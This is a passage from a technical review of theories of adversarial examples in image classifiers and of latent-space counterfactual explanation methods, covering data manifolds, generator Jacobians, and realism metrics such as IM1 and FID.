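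Their experiments are more persuasive for practical networks, because they changed the suspected cause and measured the effect. They trained a three-layer network on MNIST digits reduced to 32 principal components, dividing the first layer's starting weights by larger and larger factors, and attacked 200 images at each setting. With smaller starting weights, attacks needed larger changes, whether they could go in any direction or had to stay perpendicular to the data. The starting weights made almost no difference to attacks within the data subspace. Weight decay, a common penalty that shrinks all weights a little at every training step, also reduces the leftover weights. In small two- and three-dimensional examples, it moved the boundary away from the data.

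### How long the leftover weights matter

Haldar, Xing and Song object that the effect disappears if training runs to convergence. As training continues, the weights along the data keep growing while the leftover weights stay the same size, so the leftover weights' share of the total shrinks toward zero. Haldar and colleagues accept that the leftover weights matter when training is finite, but deny that they are the main reason for off-manifold adversarial examples.

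Real training is finite, though, and convergence can be extremely slow. In *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) studied a two-neuron network trained on two points, −1 and 1. The most robust boundary is at 0, halfway between them. They proved that gradient descent approaches this boundary, but for almost every initialization the remaining distance after $t$ steps shrinks only in proportion to $1/\ln t$. Halving the distance therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from 10,000 to 100 million. Their network has a single input, so it has no off-manifold directions and the result supports Melamed and colleagues only indirectly, but it is a good reason not to rely on what happens at convergence.

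Haldar and colleagues have another explanation for off-manifold weights, which doesn't depend on the weights' starting values. In their model, the data form clusters, and each cluster has a small random offset from the shared subspace. The offsets don't indicate where a point lies within its cluster. But at convergence the network's weight vectors are weighted sums of the training points, so they contain the offsets as well as the useful signal. The offset in any one coordinate can be tiny, but over thousands of coordinates the total can be as large as the signal. An attacker can therefore change how the network classifies an image by moving it along these offsets, without changing the useful signal in the image.

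### More room around a thin surface

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, had already given a geometric argument that doesn't involve weights. They consider a tube containing every point within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the data manifold. To resist changes this small, a classifier has to be right everywhere in the tube. The tube has as many dimensions as pixel space, even if the manifold has only 30. The difference, called the codimension, is 3,042 for a 30-dimensional manifold among 3,072-dimensional images. Training examples come from the manifold, so a boundary can separate the classes perfectly there and still cut through the tube close to the data.

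High codimension makes this possible but not inevitable. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example, is robust if the examples cover the manifold densely enough. Its boundary runs roughly midway between the classes, even away from the data. For the line in the plane, with examples spread evenly on both sides of the origin, this boundary would be vertical, so $x_2$ would not affect the classification. The distance between the boundary and the data therefore depends on the learning method as well as the codimension.

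For two-layer networks, Haldar and colleagues give upper bounds on the perturbation needed to flip a decision. The bounds depend on what they call the dimension gap, $g$, which is the difference between the dimension of the images and that of the underlying signal. As $g$ grows and the signal's dimension stays fixed, the bound on the largest change to any single coordinate in an off-manifold attack falls towards zero, roughly as $\sqrt{(\log g)/g}$. The bound on the attack's Euclidean length also falls, but it levels off above zero.

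In Euclidean length, Haldar and colleagues' bound for an on-manifold attack is comparable to the off-manifold bound or slightly smaller, so their theory doesn't establish that leaving the manifold is shorter. The off-manifold attack's clear advantage is that each pixel has to change less. These are only upper bounds, so they don't show which route is shorter for a given network. In their simulations, however, unrestricted attacks moved further off the manifold as the number of dimensions increased.

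They also added dimensions that contain no information by putting grey borders around MNIST digits, for example enlarging the images from 28 by 28 pixels to 34 by 34. The border is the same for every image, so the distances between images don't change, but networks trained on the padded images were easier to fool. With photographs of dogs and churches at 64, 128 and 320 pixels a side, higher resolution also made networks more vulnerable, although the estimated dimension of the data stayed almost constant.

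Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) found the same trend in a much larger experiment. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, they trained 192 networks on photographs of seeds and food and on AI-generated images, at four resolutions from 64 to 400 pixels a side. They shrank large originals instead of enlarging small ones, so the content stayed the same. For each network, they measured the mean squared change per pixel value at which 90% of attacks succeeded. For one seed classifier built on the image encoder CLIP, this fell tenfold, from $1.74 \times 10^{-6}$ at the lowest resolution to $1.73 \times 10^{-7}$ at the highest. On the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, the typical change fell from about a third of a level to a tenth.

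Although the mean squared change fell tenfold, the Euclidean length of the total change roughly doubled, because an image at the highest resolution has 39 times as many pixel values. This fits Haldar and colleagues' distinction between the change to each pixel and the change to the whole image, and helps explain why the noise becomes harder to see at high resolution.

Most theories of adversarial examples concern attacks that can end in any wrong class, whereas a counterfactual must reach a chosen class. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that requiring a particular target class increased the distortion only modestly, and that this increase shrank at higher resolutions. The theories are therefore relevant to counterfactual search too.

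The same study casts doubt on a family of theorems that derive adversarial examples from high dimension alone. These theorems assume that each class is spread fairly smoothly through the space, and they rely on concentration of measure, the tendency of points in many high-dimensional spaces to lie close to the boundary of any large region. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured boxes around real image classes and found that the volume of the boxes shrinks at least exponentially as the dimension grows. With the measured values, one well-known lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example falls below zero, which makes it uninformative. The study leaves open whether the trend with resolution comes mainly from the geometry of the data or from the way networks are built.

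### Measuring the angle of departure

Testing whether adversarial examples leave the manifold requires knowing where the manifold is. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) therefore introduces FONTS, a dataset of the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, which a program randomly shifts, shears, scales and rotates. Because the program defines every possible image, the manifold is known exactly.

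They attacked classifiers in pixel space, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and stopped as soon as the label changed. For every adversarial example $\tilde{x}$, they searched for the closest image $\pi(\tilde{x})$ that the program could produce with the same letter and typeface. This was almost always the original image $x$, so that

$$\lVert \tilde{x} - \pi(\tilde{x})\rVert \approx \lVert \tilde{x} - x\rVert$$

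If a change moves an image off a smooth surface and the starting point is still the closest point on that surface, the change is at a right angle to the surface. At any other angle, sliding a little way along the surface from the starting point would reach an image closer to the changed image.

The manifold of EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters, is not known, so Stutz and colleagues approximated it around each test image with the flat subspace through the image's 50 nearest neighbours. The approximation is crude, but the adversarial examples again appeared to leave the manifold almost perpendicularly. Many background pixels in these images are always black, so changing any of them is enough to leave the manifold. A search restricted to an approximate manifold also found misclassified images, but these were noticeably closer to the nearest-neighbour subspace.

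Even a random direction in 784 dimensions is almost perpendicular to any surface with only a handful of dimensions, so the right angle is not very surprising. If the surface has 50 dimensions, about 97% of the length of a random step still lies off it. The measurements confirm that pixel attacks leave the manifold, and they rule out a strong preference for directions along it. They don't show that the classifier is unusually sensitive off the manifold, as it is in the example with the weight of 10, because a classifier equally sensitive in every direction would give nearly the same angles.

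### The target class is close to everything

The geometry of the target class also matters. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied the region of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. To sample this region for "cat", they started from random noise instead of a photograph and searched pixel space until the network's confidence passed 90%.

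For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the samples varied substantially in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of a class varied in only 10 to 20, depending on the measure. Nearly all the samples looked like noise. With CLIP at full resolution, the regions for meaningful descriptions and for a string of random letters each spanned more than 135,000 of the 150,528 dimensions.

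A region that extends in almost every direction is close to any starting point. In a simplified model with ellipsoids in 3,072 dimensions, Salvatore and colleagues calculated that the expected squared distance from a random point to the region is about 500 when the region is low-dimensional and about 50 when it is full-dimensional. They also compared 18 real networks and found that lower-dimensional regions were further from random starting images, and that networks with such regions were more accurate under attack. Even the most robust networks had regions of about 250 dimensions.

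Some of this agreement follows from the sampling method. If the confident region is close to every random starting image, the search stops almost at once and the samples remain about as varied as the noise they started from. The high dimension and the short distance are then partly two measurements of the same fact, so the correlation between them is weak evidence that one causes the other. The study does clearly show that a network's "cat" region contains far more than images of cats, so a search that stops on reaching the region can stop before the image looks like a cat.

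### Linearity and slow learning

An early theory, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed, attributes adversarial examples to networks being too linear in high-dimensional spaces. The arithmetic is simple. If every pixel value may change by at most $\varepsilon$, the worst change to a linear score is

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} w^\top\delta = \varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$$

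because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, the attacker can choose the sign of each small change to match the gradient. Take a face with 12,288 values, give each a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and change each value by 0.01. With the signs matched, the score rises by 1.23. With random signs, the changes largely cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.01. This is why a search can flip a decision with noise that would be harmless if it were random.

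Linearity and the manifold account are compatible, since the example at the start of this section is linear. Linearity explains how many faint changes add up, but not whether they stay on the manifold. Salvatore and colleagues also cite evidence that linearity can't be the whole explanation. Attacks that take many small steps work better than attacks that take one large step, which suggests that the network's curvature matters. They also describe Tanay and Griffin's 2016 alternative, in which the boundary tilts so that it lies close to the data along directions in which the data vary little. The boundary in the example tilts this way, meeting the data line at less than 6 degrees.

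Tilted boundaries can also result from slow learning. Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) note in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* that reducing data to its principal components has not made networks robust in practice. This reduction should help if redundant dimensions cause the vulnerability, as the simplest version of the dimension-gap theory holds. The paper therefore defines off-manifold directions as those with low variance, whether or not they are useful.

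In their example, a classifier has to distinguish birds from insects. Wing length varies a lot and separates most of them, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. To separate the rest, the classifier has to use the presence of a beak, a feature that varies little. Gradient descent learns more slowly from low-variance features. In the models they analyse, the number of steps needed for a low-variance direction grows with the square of the ratio between the high-variance direction's standard deviation and its own, so a feature that varies a tenth as much takes about 100 times as long. The classifier can therefore reach high accuracy long before its boundary settles where it leaves the most room on both sides.

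Their experiments agree with this prediction. On MNIST and the clothing dataset Fashion-MNIST, the training loss was close to zero after about ten passes through the data, but over 1,000 passes the networks became steadily harder to attack while their ordinary accuracy hardly changed. A training method that adapts its steps to the curvature of the loss sped this up and reached about 80% accuracy under attack on MNIST, compared with 3.5% reported in earlier work for ordinary training. The gains disappeared when the networks used batch normalisation, a standard component that rescales activations during training.

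These gains may be overstated. The tests used PGD, which follows the gradient of the loss, and after very long training that gradient can become so small that the attack fails even though an adversarial example is nearby. If the results hold up under other attacks, they also suggest that a change that leaves the manifold is not necessarily meaningless noise, because a low-variance direction, such as the presence of a beak, can contain exactly the information that separates two classes.

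### What the noise contains

Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that adversarial noise contains useful information. On their account, networks rely on patterns that predict the class well in real images but that people can't perceive. In their best-known experiment, they altered images so that a network assigned them to the wrong class, labelled them with that class, and trained a network on the result. This training produced correct behaviour on ordinary images, according to Gorton and Lewis's summary in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025). An altered picture of a dog labelled "cat" still looks like a dog to a person, so whatever the network learned about cats must have come from the noise.

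Adversarial examples often transfer between independently trained networks, which is hard to explain if the noise only exploits leftover random weights. Two networks that start from different random values have different leftover weights, so noise made for one should not work on the other. The leftover weights may still contribute to the shortest route for a particular network, as Melamed and colleagues' experiments with smaller starting weights suggest, but something that different networks all learn must contribute too. Haldar, Xing and Song's cluster offsets could in principle be that shared factor, since they are a property of the data, not the network.

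Salvatore and colleagues find that the whole region a robust network assigns to a class shrinks to fewer dimensions. They argue that imperceptible features are therefore an unsatisfactory explanation, because it would imply that a robust network only needs to ignore certain features.

Gorton and Lewis propose a different mechanism, superposition. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions, which works well when only a few features are active at once. An attacker can slightly activate many features in a combination that real images rarely produce, so that their overlaps add up to a strong false signal for the target class. Since the features are useful, this would also explain why training on adversarial noise can teach a network something about real images.

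To test the idea, they trained toy networks to represent 100 features with 20 hidden units. Conditions that increased superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable, and training against attacks reduced superposition. For ResNet18, a standard image classifier, they could measure superposition only indirectly and could not change it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, cautions that deriving an attack formula from overlapping features doesn't establish that the overlap causes the vulnerability.

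These theories have different consequences for using a pixel-space counterfactual as an explanation. If the noise mostly reflects random starting weights, the counterfactual shows an accident of training that would differ if the same network were trained again. If the noise contains predictive patterns, the counterfactual shows something the classifier has learned from the data, even though a person comparing the two pictures can't see what it is. The transfer between networks and the experiment with wrong labels suggest that at least part of the noise is predictive, but neither result shows how much.

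## How does searching in latent space keep the result near the data?

Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019) presented REVISE, an early latent search method, in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*. They wanted to give rejected credit applicants realistic advice on what they could change to get a better outcome. The smallest change that flips a decision might be a large rise in income, which people in the applicant's circumstances rarely manage. A change more consistent with the data might be only a slight increase in monthly payments. Their ideal answer is the closest $x'$ that the classifier accepts and whose probability among real clients, $p(x')$, is above some threshold.

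Since nobody knows $p$, REVISE uses a generator instead. It minimises

$$\ell(f(g(z)), t) + \lambda\, d(x, g(z))$$

over codes $z$. In most of the experiments, $g$ is the decoder of a VAE trained on the same data as the classifier. The search starts from the applicant's code and stops when the decision flips. The condition on $p(x')$ no longer appears in the formula, so the advice is only as realistic as the clients that the generator produces.

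Sometimes those clients are impossible. For one person in a public dataset on credit defaults, REVISE suggested a most recent bill of about 2,060 and a largest bill over the last six months of about 1,549, but the largest bill can't be smaller than the most recent one. Another method, which looks for as few changes as possible, gave simpler but hardly more practical advice for the same person, which was to raise the latest payment from 80 to 6,010 and change marital status.

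The credit experiments also gave an early sign that encoding can cause problems. For a linear classifier, Joshi and colleagues varied $\lambda$ from 0.00001 to 10. The average movement of the code rose from 0.007 to 0.48, but the average distance between the client's original profile and the suggested one stayed at about 3,607. Most of that distance probably came from encoding and decoding the original profile rather than from the search.

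Joshi and colleagues also applied REVISE to faces, using two classifiers trained to tell black hair from blond. One was trained on the standard CelebA training images, in which most blond people are labelled female. The other was trained on a selection in which every blond person was female and every black-haired person was male. Both searches used the same VAE, which was trained without labels. A separate gender classifier changed its prediction significantly more often when the search changed hair colour for the second classifier than for the first. Because the VAE was the same, the difference comes from the hair classifiers, so at least some of what a latent search changes depends on the classifier.

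### How the generator reshapes each step

Dombrowski and colleagues used the generator's Jacobian $J$ to explain why moving the search into latent space changes the result so much. $J$ is a matrix that gives how fast each pixel value changes as each coordinate of the code changes, so a small change $\Delta z$ to the code changes the image by about $J\Delta z$.

Let $\nabla f_t(x)$ be the gradient that a pixel search would follow. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the code is $J^\top \nabla f_t(x)$, so a latent step with step size $\eta$ changes the code by $\Delta z = \eta J^\top \nabla f_t(x)$. Decoding the new code gives

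$$g(z + \Delta z) - g(z) \approx J\Delta z = \eta\, J J^\top \nabla f_t(x)$$

A pixel step from the same image would be $\eta\,\nabla f_t(x)$. To first order, a latent step changes the image by this pixel step multiplied by $JJ^\top$. The neglected terms are of order $\eta^2$, so they matter little when $\eta$ is small.

The Jacobian appears twice because it first converts the pixel gradient into a change to the code, then converts that change into a change to the image. If moving the code by 1 in some direction moves the image by only 0.01, the latent step multiplies the corresponding part of the pixel gradient by $0.01^2$, or 0.0001.

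This is enough to repair the earlier example with the classifier $f(x) = x_1 + 10x_2$ and data on the line $x_2 = 0$, where the unrestricted search moved almost straight off the line. Take a generator that has learned the line almost perfectly,

$$g(z_1, z_2) = (z_1,\ 0.01z_2)$$

with both coordinates of the code drawn from a standard bell curve. The gradient $(1, 10)$ becomes

$$JJ^\top \begin{pmatrix}1\\10\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 0.0001\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\10\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0.001\end{pmatrix}$$

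The latent search starts from $(-1, 0)$, climbs to a score of 1, and ends at about $(0.98, 0.002)$, which is in the right-hand class and still almost on the line. The unrestricted search ended at $(-0.98, 0.198)$.

This generator can produce every point in the plane, including the one where the unrestricted search ended. But the code for that point is $(-0.98, 19.8)$, whose second coordinate is almost 20 standard deviations from the average. The latent search could in principle reach that point, but only by moving ten times as far through latent space as it does to reach the right-hand class.

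A latent search can still return an adversarial example very near the data if the classifier is sensitive enough to the generator's remaining error. In the same example, if the weight on $x_2$ is −300, which fits the data equally well, the latent step points along $(1, -0.03)$ and the search reaches a score of 1 at $(-0.8, -0.006)$. This point is extremely close to the line but well inside the left-hand class, and nine tenths of the rise in score came from the movement off the line.

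### Two theorems about trained generators

The example assumes that the generator barely moves the image off the manifold. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that this holds for trained generators under certain conditions. Let $\delta$ be the thickness of the layer of data around the manifold. For each direction perpendicular to the manifold, let $s$ be the factor by which $JJ^\top$ multiplies the gradient's component in that direction. In the example, $s$ was 0.0001.

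The first theorem is about normalizing flows. Let $p$ be the distribution of real images and $q$ the distribution of images that the flow generates. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\text{KL}(p, q)$ measures how badly $q$ fits $p$ and is zero when they are identical. The theorem is that if $\text{KL}(p, q) < \varepsilon$ for some $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, then $s \to 0$ in every perpendicular direction as $\delta \to 0$.

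The proof first shows that most of the flow's images lie in the layer, $S$. Since $\ln(1/a) \ge 1 - a$,

$$\varepsilon > \int_S p \ln\frac{p}{q}\,dx \;\ge\; \int_S p\left(1 - \frac{q}{p}\right)dx = 1 - \int_S q\,dx$$

so the layer contains more than $1 - \varepsilon$ of the probability under $q$. As the layer gets thinner, the flow has to fit this probability into a smaller and smaller volume. The density of an image under a flow is the density of its code multiplied by the factor by which the inverse flow expands volume at that point. A bell curve has a maximum height, so the density of the code can't grow without limit, and the expansion has to. The inverse flow must therefore stretch the thin layer in the perpendicular directions, which means that the flow itself compresses them.

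Autoencoders and GANs need a different proof because their codes are usually shorter than the image. A generator with 512 code numbers can change an image in at most 512 independent directions at any point, and $JJ^\top$ removes the part of the gradient outside those directions. This eliminates most directions perpendicular to the manifold. The only ones left are the extra directions that a code has when it is larger than the manifold's dimension.

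For these, the second theorem assumes that the generator can produce every image on the manifold, and that its range also extends beyond the manifold in each remaining direction. Draw a line straight across the layer. Its length in the image is less than $\delta$, while the code moves some distance $L$ to trace it. Dombrowski and colleagues argue that $L$ stays fixed as the layer gets thinner, which gives approximately

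$$s < \frac{\delta^2}{L^2}$$

and so $s$ again goes to zero.

These assumptions are hard to satisfy. A GAN that produces only part of the variety in the data violates the first assumption of the second theorem. An autoencoder recovers its inputs exactly only if it is trained perfectly and its code has as many dimensions as the data. Even a perfectly trained GAN may have several codes for one photograph, and the theorem doesn't provide a method for finding any of them.

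For flows, the condition on the divergence is very strict. A CelebA image has 12,288 values, so a total divergence of 1 would mean that the flow needs only about 0.0001 bits more per value than a perfect model. The flow that Dombrowski and colleagues trained needs 1.32 bits per value. Nobody knows the figure for a perfect model, but a real flow is unlikely to come that close to it. A weaker condition would still support the limit, because the layer always contains at least $e^{-\text{KL}}$ of the flow's probability, but this minimum is close to zero when the divergence is large.

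Both theorems also describe what happens as the data become ever thinner, so they don't determine how small $s$ is for a given photograph or whether it is small enough for a given classifier. They explain why latent search should work with a good generator, but this has to be tested, and the same method failed in some later experiments.

### A test with a known manifold

Dombrowski and colleagues tested this directly on points drawn from a helix, whose equation gives the distance from any point to the curve. The helix had radius 1 and height 8, with the upper half as one class and the lower half as the other. They trained a small flow on the points and a small network to classify them, then compared 1,000 successful searches in the original space with 1,000 in the flow's latent space.

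The median distance from the helix was 0.01 for the latent search and 2.34, more than the helix's diameter, for the search in the original coordinates. At individual points on the curve, $JJ^\top$ also had the predicted form, with one large eigenvalue in the direction of the helix and two close to zero.

This confirms the mechanism, but under easy conditions. The space has only three dimensions and the points contain no noise. Photographs are much harder to model than this curve, which the flow learned in about ten minutes on an ordinary processor.

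### Digits, faces, X-rays and shoppers

No such distance is available for photographs, so Dombrowski and colleagues used indirect tests on four datasets. They turned fours into nines in MNIST and dark-haired people into blond ones in CelebA. In CheXpert, a dataset of chest X-rays, they turned images of healthy people into images showing an enlarged heart. In Mall, which contains video frames from a shopping centre, the network estimated the number of pedestrians instead of choosing a class, and the search raised the estimate to 10 or lowered it almost to 0.

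Both kinds of search reached their target in at least 98% of cases, but the resulting images differed. The pixel search changed the outputs with noise. With a flow, the latent search turned a four into a nine by closing the gap at the top, and kept the slant and width of the stroke. It brightened the middle of the X-rays, so that the heart looked larger. In the shopping centre, it added people at the edges of the frame or near dark patches, and when it removed people, it filled in the lines between the floor tiles.

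The most informative test checks whether a second, independently trained model also assigns the result to the target class. For the first three datasets, this model was a support vector machine, a simpler kind of classifier. It assigned the latent results to the target class significantly more often than the pixel results. The test is limited by the model's accuracy, which was 92% on digits, 85% on faces and 70% on X-rays. The model was also trained on the same kind of data as the first classifier, so it may share that classifier's biases. For example, if a search turned someone's hair blond and also made them look more feminine, the second model might well classify them as blond because of the feminine appearance rather than the hair.

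For the shopping centre, the second model was a slightly larger version of the pedestrian counter. After a pixel search, the first counter marked heads where nobody was standing or missed people in plain view, while the second still located people correctly. The two counters gave similar outputs after a latent search. The real frames nearest to the latent results also had pedestrian counts closer to the target, consistent with the earlier finding that the nearest neighbours of latent results more often belong to the target class.

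### IM1

Dombrowski and colleagues also used a score called IM1, which Van Looveren and Klaise had proposed. It needs two autoencoders, $\text{AE}_t$ trained only on images of the target class and $\text{AE}_o$ trained only on images of the original class:

$$\text{IM1}(x') = \frac{\lVert x' - \text{AE}_t(x')\rVert}{\lVert x' - \text{AE}_o(x')\rVert + \epsilon}$$

An autoencoder reproduces images best when they resemble its training data, so a low value means that the new image looks more like the target class than the original class. The small constant $\epsilon$ only prevents division by zero.

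| Images | MNIST | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 2.250 | 1.160 |
| After pixel search | 1.603 | 1.144 |
| After latent search | 1.056 | 0.807 |

The latent results have the lowest IM1 scores on both datasets. On CelebA, the pixel search left the score almost unchanged, as expected if the hair is still dark. On MNIST, the pixel search lowered the score considerably without drawing a nine. One likely reason is that noise which neither autoencoder can reproduce adds to both errors and pulls the ratio towards 1. The latent nines also average slightly above 1, so by IM1 they aren't clearly in the target class. Other researchers have repeatedly criticised the score, and these results suggest that it is weaker evidence than the test with a second model.

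### Close in pixels and far apart in latent space

If the theory is right, an adversarial example should be close to its original in pixel space but far from it in latent space. In the line example, the unrestricted search moved the point by only 0.2 but its code by 19.8. The latent search moved both the point and its code by about 2.

Dombrowski and colleagues found the same reversal for images. They encoded the results of both searches with the flow and measured each result's Euclidean distance to the original in both spaces. The averages below are from the preprint of their paper.

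| Dataset | Pixel distance after pixel search | Pixel distance after latent search | Latent distance after pixel search | Latent distance after latent search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.54 | 4.82 | 41.86 | 35.26 |
| CelebA | 2.84 | 19.10 | 473.72 | 138.35 |
| CheXpert | 1.59 | 13.69 | 355.50 | 64.90 |
| Mall, fewer people | 1.34 | 10.98 | 160.53 | 78.56 |
| Mall, more people | 1.33 | 15.90 | 142.50 | 116.85 |

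On CelebA, the adversarial face is almost seven times closer to the original than the counterfactual is in pixel space, but more than three times further away in latent space. The latent distance between the adversarial face and its original (474) is greater than the average latent distance between a counterfactual and all the "not blond" faces (380).

The counterfactuals' latent distances are short partly because the search starts at the original's code and takes small steps from there. The long distances of the adversarial examples are better evidence, because the pixel search never used the flow. The difference is small for MNIST and for the frames with added people. Dombrowski and colleagues attribute the weaker effect on Mall to the backgrounds, which vary little from frame to frame.

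Dombrowski and colleagues argue that the closest counterfactual should be judged by distance along the manifold, which they measure by how far the code has to move. By this measure, the face with blond hair is closer to the original than the face with noise. This avoids the awkward result of using pixel distance in Freiesleben's definition, which made the noisy face the nearest counterfactual, but the answer now depends on the generator.

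### The cost of staying close in pixels

REVISE penalises the distance between the decoded image and the original, but Dombrowski and colleagues omit this penalty. When the penalty's weight $\lambda$ is close to zero, the two methods are the same. In the journal version of their paper, Dombrowski and colleagues compared them on CelebA with the same flow and classifier, and stopped each search at a score of 0.5 instead of 0.99. A larger $\lambda$ kept the counterfactuals closer to the originals, especially in pixels, but the support vector machine accepted fewer of them and the search took longer. The table of distances suggests that this happens because the penalty pulls the search back towards adversarial images, which are closer to the original in pixels than the other images that flip the decision.

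The same comparison included two other methods. The natural adversarial example attack of Zhao and colleagues samples codes around the original instead of following a gradient. A flow's code is as large as the image, so the space to sample is enormous. The attack succeeded for only 438 of 500 faces, with a median time of 15 minutes. Van Looveren and Klaise's method changes the pixels, but adds a term that pulls the image towards a prototype, the average code of several nearby images from the target class. The support vector machine assigned its results to the target class, but they lost much of the original person's appearance. Finding the prototypes took about six minutes per face.

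Balasubramanian, Sharpe and colleagues (2020) had compared the two search spaces directly several years earlier, in *Latent-CF*. They tested the simplest latent search they could build, with an ordinary autoencoder and a loss that depends only on the classifier's score. On MNIST, they turned fours into nines and nines into fours, stopping at a score of 0.5.

| Method | In-distribution score | Pixels changed | Time per image |
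|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel search | 0.1048 | 96.9% | 0.317 s |
| Pixel search, values clipped to a valid range | 0.1121 | 60.0% | 0.394 s |
| Pixel search, Wachter and colleagues' distance | 0.1314 | 46.5% | 0.407 s |
| Prototype method | 0.1294 | 15.5% | 7.3 s |
| Latent-CF, autoencoder | 0.1326 | 29.7% | 1.380 s |
| Latent-CF, VAE | 0.1332 | 29.4% | 1.298 s |

Latent search did much better than plain pixel search on the first two measures, but only slightly better than stronger pixel methods. It took about four times as long as plain pixel search. Wachter and colleagues' distance penalizes changes to the black border around a digit, and this alone brought the in-distribution score to within 0.002 of the latent results. The prototype method changed half as many pixels as Latent-CF.

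However, the in-distribution score is a poor test of whether a result is near the data. It estimates how common each pixel's new value is among real images of the target class, then averages over all pixels, so it ignores how the values combine. Balasubramanian and colleagues' heat maps are more informative. Plain pixel search made small changes across most of the image, while Latent-CF changed pixels around the digit. The prototype method also changed the digit, but made unnecessary changes near the border.

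In another test, on loan data with six features, latent search was now faster than plain descent on the features, at 0.21 seconds against 0.72, and had the highest in-distribution score. One borrower, who earned $88,800, was almost certain to default according to the classifier. Descent on the features produced a counterfactual with an income of $177,800 and a loan of $13,200 instead of $30,000, while Latent-CF produced one with an income of $99,000 and a loan of $22,000. Both also required a credit score about 100 points higher, so even the smaller changes from Latent-CF would be hard to make.

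### When the starting image is already wrong

With VAEs and GANs, the search starts from an imperfect copy of the photograph. Dombrowski and colleagues found that a GAN added stray pixels to MNIST digits. Their CelebA GAN reproduced an arm badly and had trouble with detailed backgrounds, which changed even more during the counterfactual search. They attribute this to imperfect inversion and to the quality of the GAN.

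Such errors affect what the viewer takes to be the explanation. For VAEs and GANs, the paper's difference images compare the counterfactual with the reconstruction instead of the original photograph, which is a fair way to isolate what the search changed. But someone who compares the counterfactual with the photograph will also see the reconstruction errors and could easily conclude that the classifier relies on the background.

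Goldwasser and Hooker ran into the same problem with a newer generator. Like Latent-CF, their method, Counterfactual Attacks, has no distance penalty. They emphasise that it is easy to set up because it works with any generator that has a usable latent space and there is no $\lambda$ to tune. For CelebA they used StyleGAN3, which needed three days of further training on four graphics cards. They explained classifiers for smiling, youth, attractiveness and gender by moving each score to 0.75 or 0.25, depending on which side of 0.5 it started. They didn't compare the method with a wide range of others, so its relative image quality is unclear.

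On MNIST, they used the search to examine the classifier's mistakes. The classifier had read one 6 as a 0, and the search corrected this by lengthening the stroke at the top left. It had also read a 7 as a 1 because the tip dipped too far down. These counterfactuals move towards the true label, so the change shows what the digit lacked for the classifier to label it correctly.

Their main addition is a numerical description of what changed. For a yes-or-no attribute $a$, such as wearing lipstick, the score is

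$$\phi_a = h_a(x') - h_a(x)$$

where $h_a$ is a model's estimated probability that the image has the attribute. Training a separate image network for every attribute would be expensive. They instead fitted simple logistic regressions to the latent codes of 10,000 images. Averaging the scores over 100 counterfactuals, after reversing the sign for those that lowered the classifier's output, gives a summary of the classifier as a whole. Make-up, lipstick and arched eyebrows were among the attributes that the classifiers associated with youth, attractiveness and femininity.

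The scores depend on both the inversion and the available labels. For three faces that Goldwasser and Hooker show as failures, the reconstruction had altered the profile, eyes or hair before the search began. In another case, the search for a different gender removed a person's hair below the ears. The scores did not reflect this change because CelebA has no label for hair length.

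## How can realism be measured, and can the measures be fooled?

A paper that calls its counterfactuals realistic usually supports this with a score. For a face changed from "not blond" to "blond", the score may measure whether the result looks like a photograph, whether the person looks blond, or whether the result is close to the original face. The dark-haired face produced by the pixel search looks natural and is close to the original, and fails only because the person doesn't look blond. IM1 and the test with a second classifier check for that failure, but the most common scores often don't.

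### FID and the choice of reference images

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares two sets of images. Inception-v3, a network trained to classify photographs, turns each image into a list of features. For each set, one then computes the average of every feature, collected in a vector $\mu$, and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The distance is

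$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The first term compares the averages and the second compares the variation around them. Lower is better, and two sets with the same averages and covariances score 0.

Suppose there is only one feature, hair brightness, which averages 0 for dark-haired people and 2 for blond people, with the same spread in both groups. FID is then the squared difference between the averages. If a pixel search moves the average from 0 to 0.1, its results have an FID of 0.01 against the original faces. A perfect method, whose results have the same statistics as real blond people, gets a worse score of 4. Against real blond faces, the pixel search gets 3.61 and the perfect method gets 0.

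FID tests whether counterfactuals belong to the target class only if the reference images come from that class. Many counterfactual papers use the original images instead, so a method that changes nothing gets the best possible score. If a study turns blond faces dark-haired and dark-haired faces blond, then pools the results, perfect counterfactuals also score close to 0 because the two groups have only swapped places. Faces with invisible noise score close to 0 too, so a low score doesn't show that the hair colour changed.

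In Chowdhury and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, REVISE had the best FID, 1.96, although the classifier assigned only 2% of its results to the target class. REVISE also made the smallest pixel changes, so it probably scored well because it left the digits almost unchanged. FID and pixel distance ranked the methods in much the same order, which suggests that FID was largely measuring closeness to the original images. Chowdhury and colleagues suspect that such favourable scores come from adversarial examples, but an image that doesn't flip the classifier's decision isn't adversarial.

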